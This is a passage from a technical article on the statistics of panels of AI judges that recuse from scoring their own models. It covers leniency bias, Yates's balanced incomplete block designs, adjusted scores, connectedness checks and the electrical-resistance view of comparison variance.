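Dropping a judge distorts scores much more on a small panel. *Re-Search* used three judges, and its Gemma judge rated unrelated contestants 1.21 points above the mean of the other two judges. It rated the Gemma contestant 1.51 points above that mean. Dropping the Gemma judge would therefore lower the Gemma contestant's average by 0.50 points, 0.40 of which reflects the judge's leniency toward all contestants. In one test condition, Gemma placed second of six with 5.59. Recusal would lower its score to roughly 5.1, behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 5.44 and would keep all three judges. *Re-Search* avoided this problem in its own check by measuring how much each model's score improved when a list of candidate ideas included the right one. A judge's leniency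 raises the scores both with and without the right idea, so it cancels out of the difference. Leaving out the related judge changed the improvement by at most 0.08 points.

A developer that supplies several judges makes the bias larger. If $R_c$ is the set of judges that recuse from contestant $c$, the recused average is off by

$$-\frac{\sum_{j \in R_c} \ell_j}{K - |R_c|}$$

If two of a panel's four judges come from one developer and each scores half a point leniently, that developer's contestants lose half a point when those two judges recuse. Recusing both judges removes more leniency than recusing one, and it leaves fewer judges to dilute the loss.

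Human panels often have far more missing scores, because nobody has time to read every entry. In *Calibration with confidence*, MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2015) simulated 15 assessors scoring 3,000 items out of 100, with a standard deviation of 15 points in leniency. With two assessors per item, plain averages missed the true value by about 10 points on average, and reducing that error to 6 points took more than six assessors per item.

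MacKay and colleagues also reanalyzed a university grant competition, using data altered to protect confidentiality. Eleven assessors had graded 43 proposals, with two assessors per proposal, and the ten proposals with the highest plain averages won funding. The estimated leniencies ran from −20.7 to +14.6 points, and correcting for them would have replaced four of the ten winners. It is unclear whether the corrected list was better, because a Bayesian comparison did not clearly favor any of the methods. MacKay and colleagues suspected that two assessors per proposal were too few to tell. Leniency distorts the results much less when an AI panel loses only one judge per contestant, since most of it still cancels when contestants are compared.

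### When plain averages are still fair

Differences in judges' leniency cancel out when the same judges score both models being compared. Under a family rule, two models from one developer lose the same judges, so their averages are off by the same amount and the difference between them is still correct. On *Re-Search*, for example, GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120B would both lose the GPT-OSS judge, so plain averages could compare them. Plain averages could also compare Claude Sonnet 4.5 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, since both keep the whole panel. Comparing GPT-5.4 with Claude would be unsafe because their panels differ. If the rule bars a judge only from scoring its own answers, two models from one developer can lose different judges, and leniency then no longer cancels out.

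Designers can also remove a judge from every contestant's score. *AlienBench* did this in its check for family bias, so the judge's leniency could not favor anyone. Removing the Claude judge moved Claude Opus 5.5 up from fifth place to fourth, and the other three contestants with a judge from their own family on the panel kept their places.

Ranking contestants by their average scores is a mistake when different judges have been removed for different contestants. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, warns that such averages lack a common scale. Zhu and colleagues propose a rotation that gives every judge an equal share of every contestant's answers, but recusal makes equal shares impossible.

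### Removing judges from DistressBench

*DistressBench* shows how to check whether a judge favors models from its own family without mistaking general leniency for favoritism. Its winner, Muse Spark 1.2, was related to Llama 4 Maverick, the most lenient of the three judges, so removing that judge would be expected to lower the winner's average score even if the judge had not favored it.

Under majority voting, a panel of three judges passes a line of the checklist if two vote yes. If one judge is removed, both remaining judges must vote yes. A line that passed by two votes to one now fails if the removed judge voted yes, and a line that failed still fails. Removing any judge, even a strict one, can therefore only lower scores. Removing a lenient judge lowers them most because it cast more of the yes votes.

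Rein and colleagues measured this mechanical loss separately for each judge, using the 14 contestants that had no relative on the panel.

| Judge removed | Leniency | Change for the 14 unrelated contestants | Change for the judge's relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.073 | −0.076 | −0.047 to −0.069 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.018 | −0.061 | −0.062 to −0.063 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.055 | −0.023 | −0.019 to −0.022 |

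If the judges favored related models, those models would have lost clearly more than the unrelated contestants. The Claude models lost at most 0.002 more, and the Meta and Google models lost slightly less.

Each judge needed a separate allowance because some judges are more lenient than others. With a single average allowance of −0.053, these differences in leniency would have made Muse Spark 1.2 appear to have lost 0.016 of favoritism, and made the Google models' own judge appear to have been hard on them by about 0.03.

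The allowance is still approximate, because the mechanical loss also depends on how many lines a contestant passes by a single vote. When its own judge was removed, Maverick lost 0.029 less than the unrelated models did, which Rein and colleagues take as evidence against self-favoritism. But Maverick scored only 0.412, so it had fewer passing lines to lose. A very strong contestant might also have few narrow passes, and an average allowance could then hide a little favoritism toward the winner. This is less of a worry because the second panel, which had no Meta judge, put the same five models on top in the same order, and Muse Spark 1.2 still led by a statistically significant margin.

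Rein and colleagues also built a ranking that removed the related judge for each of the eleven contestants with a relative on the panel, without correcting for the mechanical loss. Its rank correlation with the original was 0.945 and the winner stayed the same, but some models moved by as many as five places. Muse Glimmer 30B, third in the original ranking with 0.806, dropped to 0.740 without the Maverick judge. It fell behind at least four models that kept all three judges, including Kimi K2P6 at 0.752, even though removing Maverick lowered its score less than it lowered the scores of unrelated models on average.

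## How does an incomplete block analysis remove differences in leniency?

An incomplete block analysis compares contestants through the judges they share. On the MT-Bench panel of Zhu and colleagues, three judges unrelated to Gemini or GPT scored both. Claude scored Gemini 0.19 points higher than GPT, Llama 0.17 higher and Qwen 0.11 higher. A judge's leniency cancels out of these gaps because the same judge gave both scores. Gemini's average after recusal is nevertheless 0.26 points below GPT's, because recusal left the two with different sets of judges. The analysis combines all the within-judge gaps, direct and indirect, into one adjusted score per contestant.

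### Balanced incomplete blocks

Yates (1936) developed the method in *Incomplete Randomized Blocks* at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England. Experimenters got their most precise comparisons within natural groups, but those groups were often too small to hold every treatment. A litter can't be relied on for more than six or eight suitable piglets, and a pair of identical twins allows only two treatments. Comparing within small groups was still worthwhile. For counts of virus lesions on tobacco leaves, Yates found that comparing the two halves of each leaf gave 2.59 times the information of a standard layout using whole leaves.

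Yates's solution was the balanced incomplete block design. One of his examples spreads six treatments over ten blocks of three. Five numbers describe any such design, and the last column gives their values for a panel of $K$ models where each model judges every answer except its own.

| Symbol | Meaning on a judging panel | Yates's example | One recusal per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | contestants | 6 | $K$ |
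| $b$ | judges | 10 | $K$ |
| $r$ | judges per contestant | 5 | $K-1$ |
| $k$ | contestants per judge | 3 | $K-1$ |
| $\lambda$ | judges shared by each pair of contestants | 2 | $K-2$ |

Two counting identities tie these numbers together:

$$vr = bk \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda(v-1) = r(k-1)$$

Both sides of the first identity equal the total number of scores in the table, added up by contestant on one side and by judge on the other. Both sides of the second equal the number of times one contestant shares a judge with a rival. The contestant shares $\lambda$ judges with each of its $v-1$ rivals, which makes $\lambda(v-1)$, and each of its $r$ judges scores $k-1$ rivals, which makes $r(k-1)$. In Yates's example, both sides equal 30 in the first identity and 10 in the second. For the recusing panel, they equal $K(K-1)$ and $(K-1)(K-2)$.

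Yates noted that blocks one unit short of a full set are easy to construct by omitting every treatment equally often. A panel does this automatically when every judge skips its own model. This is also the best pattern if each judge has to skip one contestant. *Using graphs to find the best block designs* (Bailey and Cameron, 2011) reports a proof that a balanced design, where one exists, has the lowest average variance across all pairwise comparisons among designs with the same numbers of blocks, treatments and units per block.

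### The estimator

The analysis treats interaction and noise together as error, and it chooses the qualities and leniencies that minimize the sum of squared errors over the cells that exist. For a balanced design, this takes only a few lines of arithmetic. In the notation of Purdue University's *Least Squares Estimation*, a page of course notes, the calculation starts with

$$Q_i = T_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{judges of } i} B_j$$

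where $T_i$ is the total of the scores contestant $i$ received and $B_j$ is the total of the scores judge $j$ gave. Dividing $B_j$ by $k$ gives that judge's mean score, so $Q_i$ is the contestant's total minus the mean scores of the judges who produced it. The estimated effect, meaning the contestant's quality relative to the average contestant, is

$$\hat q_i = \frac{k}{\lambda v}\,Q_i$$

Adding the mean of all the scores puts the result back on the original scale.

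In the invented four-by-four grid, contestants A and C both have totals of 20.0 and averages of 6.67 after recusal, although their true qualities are 7.0 and 6.5. A's three judges have mean scores of 7.00, 6.33 and 6.00, which sum to 19.33. Subtracting that sum from A's total gives $Q_A$ = +0.67. C's judges include the lenient judge A, so their means sum to 20.67 and $Q_C$ = −0.67. Multiplying each $Q$ by 3/(2 × 4) = 0.375 gives effects of +0.25 and −0.25, and adding the grand mean of 6.75 recovers 7.0 and 6.5 exactly. The same fit estimates judge A's leniency at 1.0, so it correctly predicts 8.0 for the empty cell, judge A's score for contestant A.

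The multiplier is necessary because subtracting judges' means removes some quality along with the leniency. A judge's mean includes its score for contestant $i$, so a strong contestant raises the very figure that the formula subtracts. The judge's mean also depends on which rivals it scored. If the effects sum to zero, the leniencies cancel and

$$Q_i = r q_i - \frac{r q_i - \lambda q_i}{k} = \frac{r(k-1)+\lambda}{k}\,q_i = \frac{\lambda v}{k}\,q_i$$

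where the last step uses the second counting identity.

A regression with one term for each judge and one for each contestant gives exactly the adjusted scores above when the table is balanced. It also works when the pattern of missing scores is irregular, provided the table is connected. A simpler method is to subtract each judge's mean from its scores and then average the results for each contestant. In a balanced table, this gives $Q_i/r$, which multiplies every difference between contestants by the same factor, 0.94 on a panel of five and 0.75 on a panel of three, and so preserves their order. In an unbalanced table, the simpler method can change the order because one judge may have scored mostly strong contestants and another mostly weak ones.

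### The five-judge table again

With the diagonal of the MT-Bench table deleted, the judges gave mean scores of 8.768 (Gemini), 7.275 (GPT), 7.605 (Claude), 8.810 (Llama) and 7.940 (Qwen). The last four judged Gemini, and their means sum to 31.63. The multiplier is 4/(3 × 5) = 0.267, and the grand mean is 8.08.

| Contestant | Total received | Sum of its judges' means | $Q$ | Effect | Adjusted score | Recused average |
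|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.88 | 31.63 | +2.25 | +0.60 | 8.68 | 8.47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.92 | 33.12 | +1.80 | +0.48 | 8.56 | 8.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.55 | 32.79 | +1.76 | +0.47 | 8.55 | 8.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.61 | 31.59 | −0.98 | −0.26 | 7.82 | 7.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.63 | 32.46 | −4.83 | −1.29 | 6.79 | 6.91 |

Gemini returns to first place. GPT's total score is about a point higher than Gemini's, but its judges' average scores add up to 1.49 points more than those of Gemini's judges. This is because Gemini judges GPT, while GPT, which gives lower scores on average, judges Gemini.

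Gemini's lead over GPT is now 0.12, compared with 0.03 in the complete table, which included the self-scores. The fit predicts what each judge would have given its own model without favoritism. Gemini's predicted self-score is 9.52 and its actual self-score was 9.88, an excess of 0.36. GPT's predicted self-score is 7.87 and its actual self-score was 8.67, an excess of 0.80. The complete table averaged one-fifth of each excess into the contestant's score, which raised GPT's score by about 0.09 more than Gemini's. These excesses are larger and differ more than the ones computed from the complete table, where each self-score had raised the averages it was compared with.

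The correction can also shrink a leader's margin. On MindEval, the mental-health benchmark, Claude is the strongest contestant and its judge is the strictest. Claude's recused average benefits because it excludes that judge's scores. Claude leads GPT by 0.35 points on the 1 to 5 scale before the adjustment and by 0.25 after it.

### Strict judges and hostile judges

Yates gave a second version of the formula for blocks that hold more than half the treatments. It uses the totals of the blocks that lack a treatment. On a recusing panel there is only one of those, the contestant's own judge, so the adjusted gap between contestants $i$ and $m$ becomes

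$$\hat q_i - \hat q_m = \frac{(K-1)(T_i - T_m) + (B_i - B_m)}{K(K-2)}$$

where $B_i$ is the total that contestant $i$'s own judge gave to the other models. For Gemini and GPT this is (4 × (33.88 − 34.92) + (35.07 − 29.10))/15 = 0.12.

This version gives a judge's own model no advantage when the judge is equally generous or harsh to all its rivals, even though a model seems to earn credit for generosity. Suppose judge $i$ marks every rival down by $d$ points. Each rival's total falls by $d$, which lowers $(K-1)T$ by $(K-1)d$. The judge's own total falls by $d$ for each of its $K-1$ rivals, so $B_i$ also falls by $(K-1)d$. Its own model therefore loses as much as each rival does, and the gaps between models stay the same. With recused averages, by contrast, a judge on a panel of five could give its own model a quarter-point advantage by marking every rival down by one point.

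The analysis does not fully remove a judge's hostility toward one rival. If judge $i$ takes $d$ points off contestant $m$ alone, then $(K-1)T_m$ falls by $(K-1)d$ and $B_i$ falls by only $d$. After the division, contestant $i$ has gained $d/K$ on its target but lost $d/(K(K-2))$ to every other contestant, because its judge now looks slightly strict. On a panel of five, a contestant whose judge takes one point off a rival gains 0.20 points on that rival and loses 0.07 to each of the others.

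To overturn Gemini's 0.12-point lead, the GPT judge would have had to lower Gemini's score by about 0.60 points. There is no sign that it did. It scored Gemini 0.21 points higher than the fitted quality and leniency predict, and the Gemini judge scored GPT 0.31 points higher than predicted. A fit can hide part of an attack because the attacked score also affects the prediction. On a table this size, slightly more than half of a change to one score remains in the residual, the difference between the actual and the fitted score.

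### The price of the missing cells

Recusal makes comparisons less precise even when the correction works perfectly. If the error in one cell has variance $\sigma^2$, the adjusted gap between any two contestants has variance

$$\frac{2k}{\lambda v}\,\sigma^2 = \frac{2(K-1)}{K(K-2)}\,\sigma^2$$

A complete panel with no favoritism would have a variance of $2\sigma^2/K$, so recusal multiplies the variance by $(K-1)/(K-2)$. Part of the increase comes from having one score fewer per contestant. The rest comes from having to estimate leniency, and Yates measured it with an efficiency factor, which compares an incomplete design with a complete one that has the same number of scores per contestant:

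$$E = \frac{1-1/k}{1-1/v} = \frac{K(K-2)}{(K-1)^2}$$

| Judges and contestants, $K$ | Efficiency $E$ | Variance of a gap, relative to a complete panel | Degrees of freedom for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.50 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 1.33 | 11 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 1.17 | 41 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 1.10 | 109 |

The last column counts the independent pieces of information left for estimating $\sigma^2$ after the fit. A panel of three has six scores, and estimating qualities and leniencies uses five of them, so the panel can produce adjusted scores but almost no evidence about how far to trust them. With about eight or more judges, this loss of information is small.

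The size of $\sigma^2$ matters more than the multiplier. In the MT-Bench table, the residuals give an estimate of 0.225 for $\sigma^2$. The published confidence intervals imply that the choice of 80 questions accounts for at most 0.007 of this. Nearly all of the rest is judge-by-contestant interaction, which more questions would not reduce.

How much of that error applies to Gemini's lead depends on the claim. If the claim is about judges of this general kind, and these five are a sample, the standard error of the gap is 0.35. If the claim is about this fixed panel, the interactions in the twenty observed cells are part of the panel's verdict, and only the empty cells are uncertain. For example, the fit assumes no interaction between Gemini's judge and Gemini's answers, but the judge might have scored them somewhat higher or lower, as it does with the answers of unrelated models. The empty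 cells contribute a variance of $2\sigma^2/(K(K-2))$, which gives a standard error of 0.17.

Gemini, GPT and Claude are still tied by either standard. Llama is 0.73 below Claude, a gap of about four standard errors for the fixed panel and about two for the wider claim.

Yates's worked example shows the risk of trusting one small balanced table. He assigned seven identical dummy treatments to rats from seven litters, and the analysis showed a significant difference between the treatments. The arithmetic was correct, but the difference arose because one treatment had, by chance, gone to the best-performing rat in three of its four litters.

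### Fixed or random leniency

The estimator above treats leniencies as fixed and so makes no assumption about their distribution. The alternative treats them as random draws from a population of judges. Statistical software often offers both. IMSL, a library of statistical routines, calls the fixed version an "intrablock analysis" and the random version an "interblock analysis".

The random version can also estimate quality from the judges' totals. A judge never scores its own model, so a low total is some evidence that the missing model is strong. This evidence is weak, because the judge may just be strict, but it is independent of the within-judge comparisons. An analyst can average the two estimates, weighting each by its precision. *The recovery of inter‐block information in balanced incomplete block designs* (Yates, 1940) sets out this procedure for balanced designs.

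In *The Gain in Efficiency Resulting from the Use of Balanced Designs*, Yates (1938) analyzed a nutrition trial in which 24 schoolchildren each received three of four treatments, one per school term. Every treatment was missing for six children, so the trial was six copies of the four-by-four grid, with children in place of judges. Yates showed that the plain treatment means were a weighted average of the within-child and between-child estimates, in a ratio of 8 to 1. This weighting is ideal if children don't differ in their underlying growth rates. They didn't differ noticeably in weight gain, so the plain means were fine for that measure. They did differ in height gain, for which the adjusted means held over 97% of the available information, compared with 82% for the plain means.

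For a panel of five the weights are 15 to 1, which gives another explanation of why Gemini's recused average went wrong. Gemini's judge gave a total of 35.07 and GPT's gave 29.10, so the between-judge estimate places Gemini 5.97 points *below* GPT, on a scale that runs from 1 to 10. The recused averages combine that figure with the adjusted gap:

$$\tfrac{15}{16}(0.12) + \tfrac{1}{16}(-5.97) = -0.26$$

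A weight of one-sixteenth on an absurd estimate was enough to reverse the order.

A random-effects analysis would reduce that weight, because it also estimates how much judges differ in leniency. On this table, the between-judge estimate would get less than 1% of the weight, and Gemini's lead would shrink from 0.12 to 0.07, a modest change but in the wrong direction.

The error comes from assuming that a judge's leniency is unrelated to the quality of the model it recuses from. On MT-Bench the strongest contestant, Gemini, is also the most lenient judge, so some of its leniency lowers its estimated quality. On MindEval the strongest contestant is the strictest judge, so the same error would exaggerate its lead. Zhu and colleagues found no consistent link between a judge's strictness and its capability, so the errors might cancel over many panels. They don't cancel for a developer who uses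 one fixed panel, because the same error distorts every ranking that panel produces.

Small panels have a further problem, because the ideal weights depend on a variance that can't be estimated precisely from a few judges. *Use of Inter-Block Information to Obtain Uniformly Better Estimators* (Shah, 1964) studies designs in which every pair of blocks shares the same number of treatments, as every pair of judges does on a recusing panel. With six or more blocks, the usual procedure is always more precise than the within-block estimate, provided its assumptions hold. With four or five, it can be less precise when blocks differ a lot. The procedure is guaranteed to improve precision for any design if the variance between blocks is at most twice the variance within them, but on the MT-Bench table the ratio is about 8.6.

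Fixed effects are therefore the better choice for a small named panel. They give up very little information and remain correct however a judge's leniency is related to the quality of what it scores. The choice has little effect on the adjusted scores in a model fitted to thousands of single-prompt scores with no interaction term, because such a model gives the between-judge estimate almost no weight. However, the model's standard errors are far too small because it treats every prompt as independent evidence about a judge's fixed preferences.

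### The same table in psychology and plant breeding

Two other fields also analyze square tables with an empty diagonal. *A New Round Robin Analysis of Variance for Social Interaction Data* (Warner, Kenny and Stoto, 1979) covers groups in which everyone rates or interacts with everyone else. Each score has an actor effect (how one person treats people in general), a partner effect (how people in general treat the other person) and a relationship effect specific to the pair. On a judging panel, these correspond to leniency, quality and interaction. Psychologists estimate the partner effect with a formula that is algebraically identical to the adjusted score, including the credit for the ratings a person gave to others.

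Plant breeders get the same table when they cross every line with every other. *Concept of General and Specific Combining Ability in Relation to Diallel Crossing Systems* (Griffing, 1956) covers several layouts, including one with both directions of each cross but no self-fertilized plants. Leaving the diagonal empty makes sense there because a self-fertilized plant is often weaker than a hybrid and is a poor guide to how its line performs in crosses. Griffing's method gives each line one general value, averaged over its crosses as mother and as father. That step would be a mistake on a judging panel because it would average a model's quality with its leniency.

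The psychological version is more useful for AI panels because it allows a person's actor and partner effects to be correlated. This corresponds to a correlation between leniency and quality, which the ordinary random-effects analysis assumes is zero. Estimating the correlation requires far more than five judges, and even the twelve in *Agents-as-Peers* are few for this purpose.

Psychologists also ask whether relationship effects are mutual, so that if one person particularly likes another, the liking is returned. On the MT-Bench panel they are mutual, since the two residuals have the same sign in all ten pairs of models. Gemini, GPT and Claude each scored the other two higher than the fit predicts, as Llama and Qwen did each other, and every score between the two groups was lower than predicted.

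Differences in how widely the judges spread their scores could by themselves produce this apparent split into two cliques, without any mutual liking. The Llama judge's four scores span only 0.67 points and the Qwen judge's only 0.15, while the other three judges' scores span between 2.1 and 2.7. Narrow scoring favors weak contestants and wide scoring favors strong ones, and the strong models on this panel happen to be the ones that score widely. These judges therefore differ by more than a constant, so subtracting one leniency figure per judge can't fully correct for their differences.

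## Which patterns of recusal make models hard or impossible to compare?

An analysis can estimate leniency only if the judges' scores overlap in the right places. Suppose two developers each enter one model, and each model judges only the other. Apart from interaction and noise, the two scores are

$$y_{AB} = q_B + \ell_A \qquad\text{and}\qquad y_{BA} = q_A + \ell_B$$

where the first letter is the judge and the second the contestant. Their difference is $(q_B - q_A) + (\ell_A - \ell_B)$. Quality and leniency are completely confounded, so no number of prompts can separate them.

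Adding a neutral judge N that scores both contestants makes them comparable. N's leniency cancels out of the difference between its scores, $y_{NA} - y_{NB}$, which has variance $2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the error variance of a single score, including the interaction between judge and contestant. The developers' own judges add no information to this comparison. Judge A, for example, scores only contestant B, so the fit can match that score exactly by adjusting judge A's leniency, whatever B's quality. Bailey and Cameron, in *Combinatorics of optimal designs*, call a block with only one treatment "wasted effort" for this reason. The comparison therefore depends entirely on judge N, including any bias it has toward A or B.

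A neutral contestant can also link the two judges. MacKay and colleagues describe panels that calibrate their assessors on a common set of items, which may lie outside the set under evaluation. If judges A and B both score an unrelated model C, the gap between contestants A and B is

$$(y_{BA} - y_{BC}) - (y_{AB} - y_{AC})$$

This uses four scores, so its variance is $4\sigma^2$, twice that of the neutral judge's comparison. With $n$ unrelated contestants, the variance is $(2 + 2/n)\sigma^2$. The method assumes that each judge is as lenient toward the calibration answers as toward the answers being ranked.

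### Checking that a table is connected

A design is connected if a chain of shared judges links every pair of contestants. To check this, we can draw a point for each judge and contestant, and a line from each judge to every contestant it may score. We then start at one contestant, mark every judge joined to it, then every contestant joined to those judges, and continue until there is nothing new to mark. If any contestant remains unmarked, comparing it with the marked ones requires further assumptions.

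Under a family rule, a panel with only two developers always fails this check. Each developer's judges score only the other developer's models, so the drawing splits into two separate pieces. Adding more judges from either developer would not connect them. The panel can still compare models from the same developer, because the same judges score them.

MacKay and colleagues show that the fitted qualities and leniencies are unique, apart from one arbitrary constant, if and only if the drawing is connected. If it is disconnected, each piece has its own arbitrary constant. Software may print a ranking anyway. A regression that penalizes large coefficients or treats leniencies as random draws will produce a gap between the pieces, but that gap depends on assumptions about leniency that can't be tested with the scores.

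Pairwise judging needs a connected table too. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) presents a method for ranking contestants from pairwise verdicts. It uses a graph in which only the contestants are points, and two are joined if some judge has compared them. The method assumes that this graph is connected, and the paper notes that allocating comparisons at random could make that very likely. But recusal isn't random. A judge that recuses from its own model can't compare it with anything, so neither of two developers' judges can compare those developers' models with each other.

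### Variance as electrical resistance

Connected tables can still give very imprecise comparisons. Tjur (1987), in *Block Designs and Electrical Networks*, found a way to read the precision off the same drawing. Treat each line as a one-ohm resistor. The variance of the adjusted gap between contestants $i$ and $k$ is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat q_i - \hat q_k) = R_{ik}\,\sigma^2$$

where $R_{ik}$ is the electrical resistance between their two points. Bailey and Cameron give the result for judges with equal workloads, and Tjur's version also covers unequal ones.

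The rule works because variances and resistances combine in the same way. A judge that scores both contestants forms a path of two resistors, with a resistance of 2 ohms, and the difference between its two scores has variance $2\sigma^2$. Variances add along a chain of comparisons, as resistances do in series. Separate chains between the same two contestants give independent estimates, and the variance of their best weighted average follows the formula for parallel resistors. Tjur also showed that if one ampere flows between the two contestants, the current through each resistor equals the size of the weight that the estimate gives to that score. A judge with only one score is a dead end, so no current flows through its resistor and its score gets no weight.

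With three models that each judge the other two, the drawing is a ring of six lines. Contestants A and B are joined by a short route through judge C, with a resistance of 2 ohms, and a long route through judge B, contestant C and judge A, with a resistance of 4 ohms. Together they give

$$R_{AB} = \frac{1}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac14} = \frac43$$

so the variance is $1.33\sigma^2$. Two-thirds of the weight goes to judge C's direct comparison and one-third to the indirect one.

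Suppose developer B trained its model on judge A's text, so judge A must also recuse from contestant B. This cuts the ring into a chain. Contestants B and C no longer share a judge and can be compared only through contestant A, so the variance of their estimated gap rises to $4\sigma^2$. The variances of the other two gaps rise to $2\sigma^2$. Although the conflict is between A and B, the comparison between B and C loses the most precision. Judge A's remaining score, for contestant C, no longer contributes to any comparison.

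An extra recusal increases variance much less in larger panels. The table gives variances in multiples of $\sigma^2$ for panels of $K$ models that judge one another.

| $K$ | Each judge recuses from its own model | Worst gap after one more recusal | Each judge recuses from its own model, with a neutral judge added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | impossible | impossible | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
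| 4 | 0.75 | 1.09 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

Designers may discover further conflicts after scoring has begun, so a table should stay connected if it loses a few more cells. Bailey and Cameron point out that a design can stay connected after losing any two scores only if every contestant has at least three. The four-by-four grid meets this condition and does stay connected after any two further recusals, while the three-model ring stays connected after only one.

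For an irregular table, a computer can find the resistances before anyone collects a score. Build a matrix with one row and one column for each judge and contestant. Put the number of lines at each point on the diagonal, −1 wherever a line joins two points, and 0 elsewhere. If $M$ is the Moore–Penrose inverse of this matrix, a standard substitute for the inverse when none exists, then

$$R_{ik} = M_{ii} + M_{kk} - 2M_{ik}$$

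Check for connectedness first, because the formula also returns a finite, meaningless number for two points in separate pieces.

The resistance rule assumes that errors in different cells are independent. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, the correlation between two judges' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. A second judge that shares many of the first one's errors adds less precision than an independent parallel route would.

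### Families with several contestants

Suppose $F$ families each supply one judge and $m$ contestants, and every judge recuses from its whole family. Two models from the same family are scored by the same $F-1$ judges, so the estimated gap between them has variance $2\sigma^2/(F-1)$, the same as in a complete table with $F-1$ judges. Recusal therefore affects their comparison only by removing one score from each model.

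To compare families, average the $m$ scores that each judge gives to a family. Each average still contains the judge's full leniency, but its error variance is only $\sigma^2/m$. These averages form an $F$-by-$F$ table with an empty diagonal, so the gap between two family averages has variance

$$\frac{2(F-1)}{F(F-2)}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

A complete table with the same number of scores per contestant would give $\frac{2}{F-1}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{m}$. Dividing the second variance by the first gives the efficiency

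$$\frac{F(F-2)}{(F-1)^2}$$

The family size $m$ cancels, so the efficiency is the same as with one contestant per judge. With two families, the efficiency is zero because the table is disconnected.

The gap between two individual models from different families can be estimated somewhat more precisely, because the estimate also uses within-family comparisons, which lose no precision. With three families of two models each, its variance is $1.17\sigma^2$, compared with $1.00\sigma^2$ in the complete table, so the efficiency is 0.86 instead of 0.75. The extra models help because they provide more scores for estimating leniency.

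This gain disappears if a judge's biases apply to a whole family. A judge biased against one developer's style may score all of that developer's models too low, and averaging over those models won't remove the error. The efficiency for individual models then falls back to $F(F-2)/(F-1)^2$. Models from one developer often write alike, so designers should plan with the lower figure.

Contestants with no relative on the panel can make up for having few families of judges, because every judge can score them. Suppose Rein and colleagues had applied a family rule to *DistressBench* and fitted an additive model to the judges' separate scores instead of taking a majority vote. The 14 unrelated contestants would have allowed a precise estimate of how the three judges differed in leniency. Two models from different conflicted families would each have kept two judges, and the estimated difference between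 the models would have had a variance of at most about $1.03\sigma^2$, compared with $1.00\sigma^2$ if the leniencies were known exactly.

### Ranking unbalanced tables

Balanced designs are the best choice when they exist because they spread information evenly. A judge that scores $k$ contestants supplies $k-1$ units of information about their differences, since estimating its leniency uses up one unit. The judges' workloads therefore fix the total. The design determines how that total is divided among the $v-1$ independent ways in which $v$ contestants can differ. If the amounts are $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_{v-1}$, the average variance of a gap is

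$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{v-1}\left(\frac{1}{\theta_1} + \dots + \frac{1}{\theta_{v-1}}\right)$$

For a fixed total, this is smallest when all the $\theta$s are equal, and a balanced design makes them equal. Kiefer showed in 1975 that balanced designs are also best on many other criteria.

The three-model ring has three units of information, split evenly into 1.5 and 1.5. The extra recusal reduces the total to two units, split into 0.5 and 1.5, and doubles the average variance from $1.33\sigma^2$ to $2.67\sigma^2$. If the remaining two units were split evenly, the average variance would be $2.00\sigma^2$.

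Conflicts of interest rarely leave a balanced table, so designers need a criterion for comparing unbalanced ones. The average variance over all pairs of contestants is a natural choice when the whole ranking matters. The largest variance for any pair matters more when the panel must support a claim about any two contestants. *Magis-Bench* shows how both criteria respond to a wider recusal rule.

| Judges recuse from | Average variance | Variance of the worst pair |
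|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0.50\sigma^2$ | $0.50\sigma^2$ |
| Themselves | $0.53\sigma^2$ | $0.68\sigma^2$ |
| Their whole family | $0.61\sigma^2$ | $1.00\sigma^2$ |

The average hardly changes, because 14 contestants keep all four judges under either rule. Under the family rule, the worst pairs are those of two Gemini models, each of which keeps only two judges. A designer who mainly wants to know which Gemini model is best should therefore look at the worst pair, not the average.

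When each judge scores very few contestants, different criteria can favor completely different designs. *Conflicts between optimality criteria for block designs with low replication* (Bailey, 2013) examines designs with blocks of two, where each judge scores two contestants. Suppose there are twelve judges and twelve contestants. If the pairs form a ring, the variance of the estimated difference between two contestants averages $4.33\sigma^2$ and is at worst $6\sigma^2$. The best design in which eleven judges share one reference contestant lowers the average to $3.42\sigma^2$ and the worst to $4\sigma^2$. However, the ring gives a smaller joint confidence region for all the contestants' qualities, which is a third criterion. It also stays connected if any single score is lost, whereas the other design has nine contestants with only one judge each, so losing one score can disconnect it.

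### Where a neutral judge helps most

A neutral judge that scores every contestant adds exactly 1 to each $\theta$. This raises the smallest $\theta$s by the largest proportion, so the least precise comparisons improve most. *Optimal BIBD-extended designs* (Cakiroglu and Cameron, 2019) studies a similar effect, in which adding the blocks of a balanced design raises every $\theta$ by the same amount. In the three-model panel with the extra recusal, the $\theta$s rise from 0.5 and 1.5 to 1.5 and 2.5. The variance of the least precise gap falls from $4\sigma^2$ to $1.33\sigma^2$, and that of the other two from $2\sigma^2$ to $0.93\sigma^2$. On a panel of eight models with one recusal per judge, adding a neutral judge reduces the variance of every gap by only 13%.

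If the budget allows the neutral judge to score only two contestants, it adds a two-ohm path between them, which changes their resistance from $R$ to

$$\frac{2R}{R+2}$$

To reduce the worst variance, this path should usually join the pair with the highest resistance. In the three-model example, a neutral judge that scores contestants B and C closes the chain into a ring again and returns the variance of all three gaps to $1.33\sigma^2$. If it scored A and B instead, the variance of the gap between them would fall to $1\sigma^2$, but that of the gap between B and C would still be $3\sigma^2$.

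On an otherwise balanced panel, the neutral judge improves the comparison between two leading models just as much by scoring only those two as by scoring every model.

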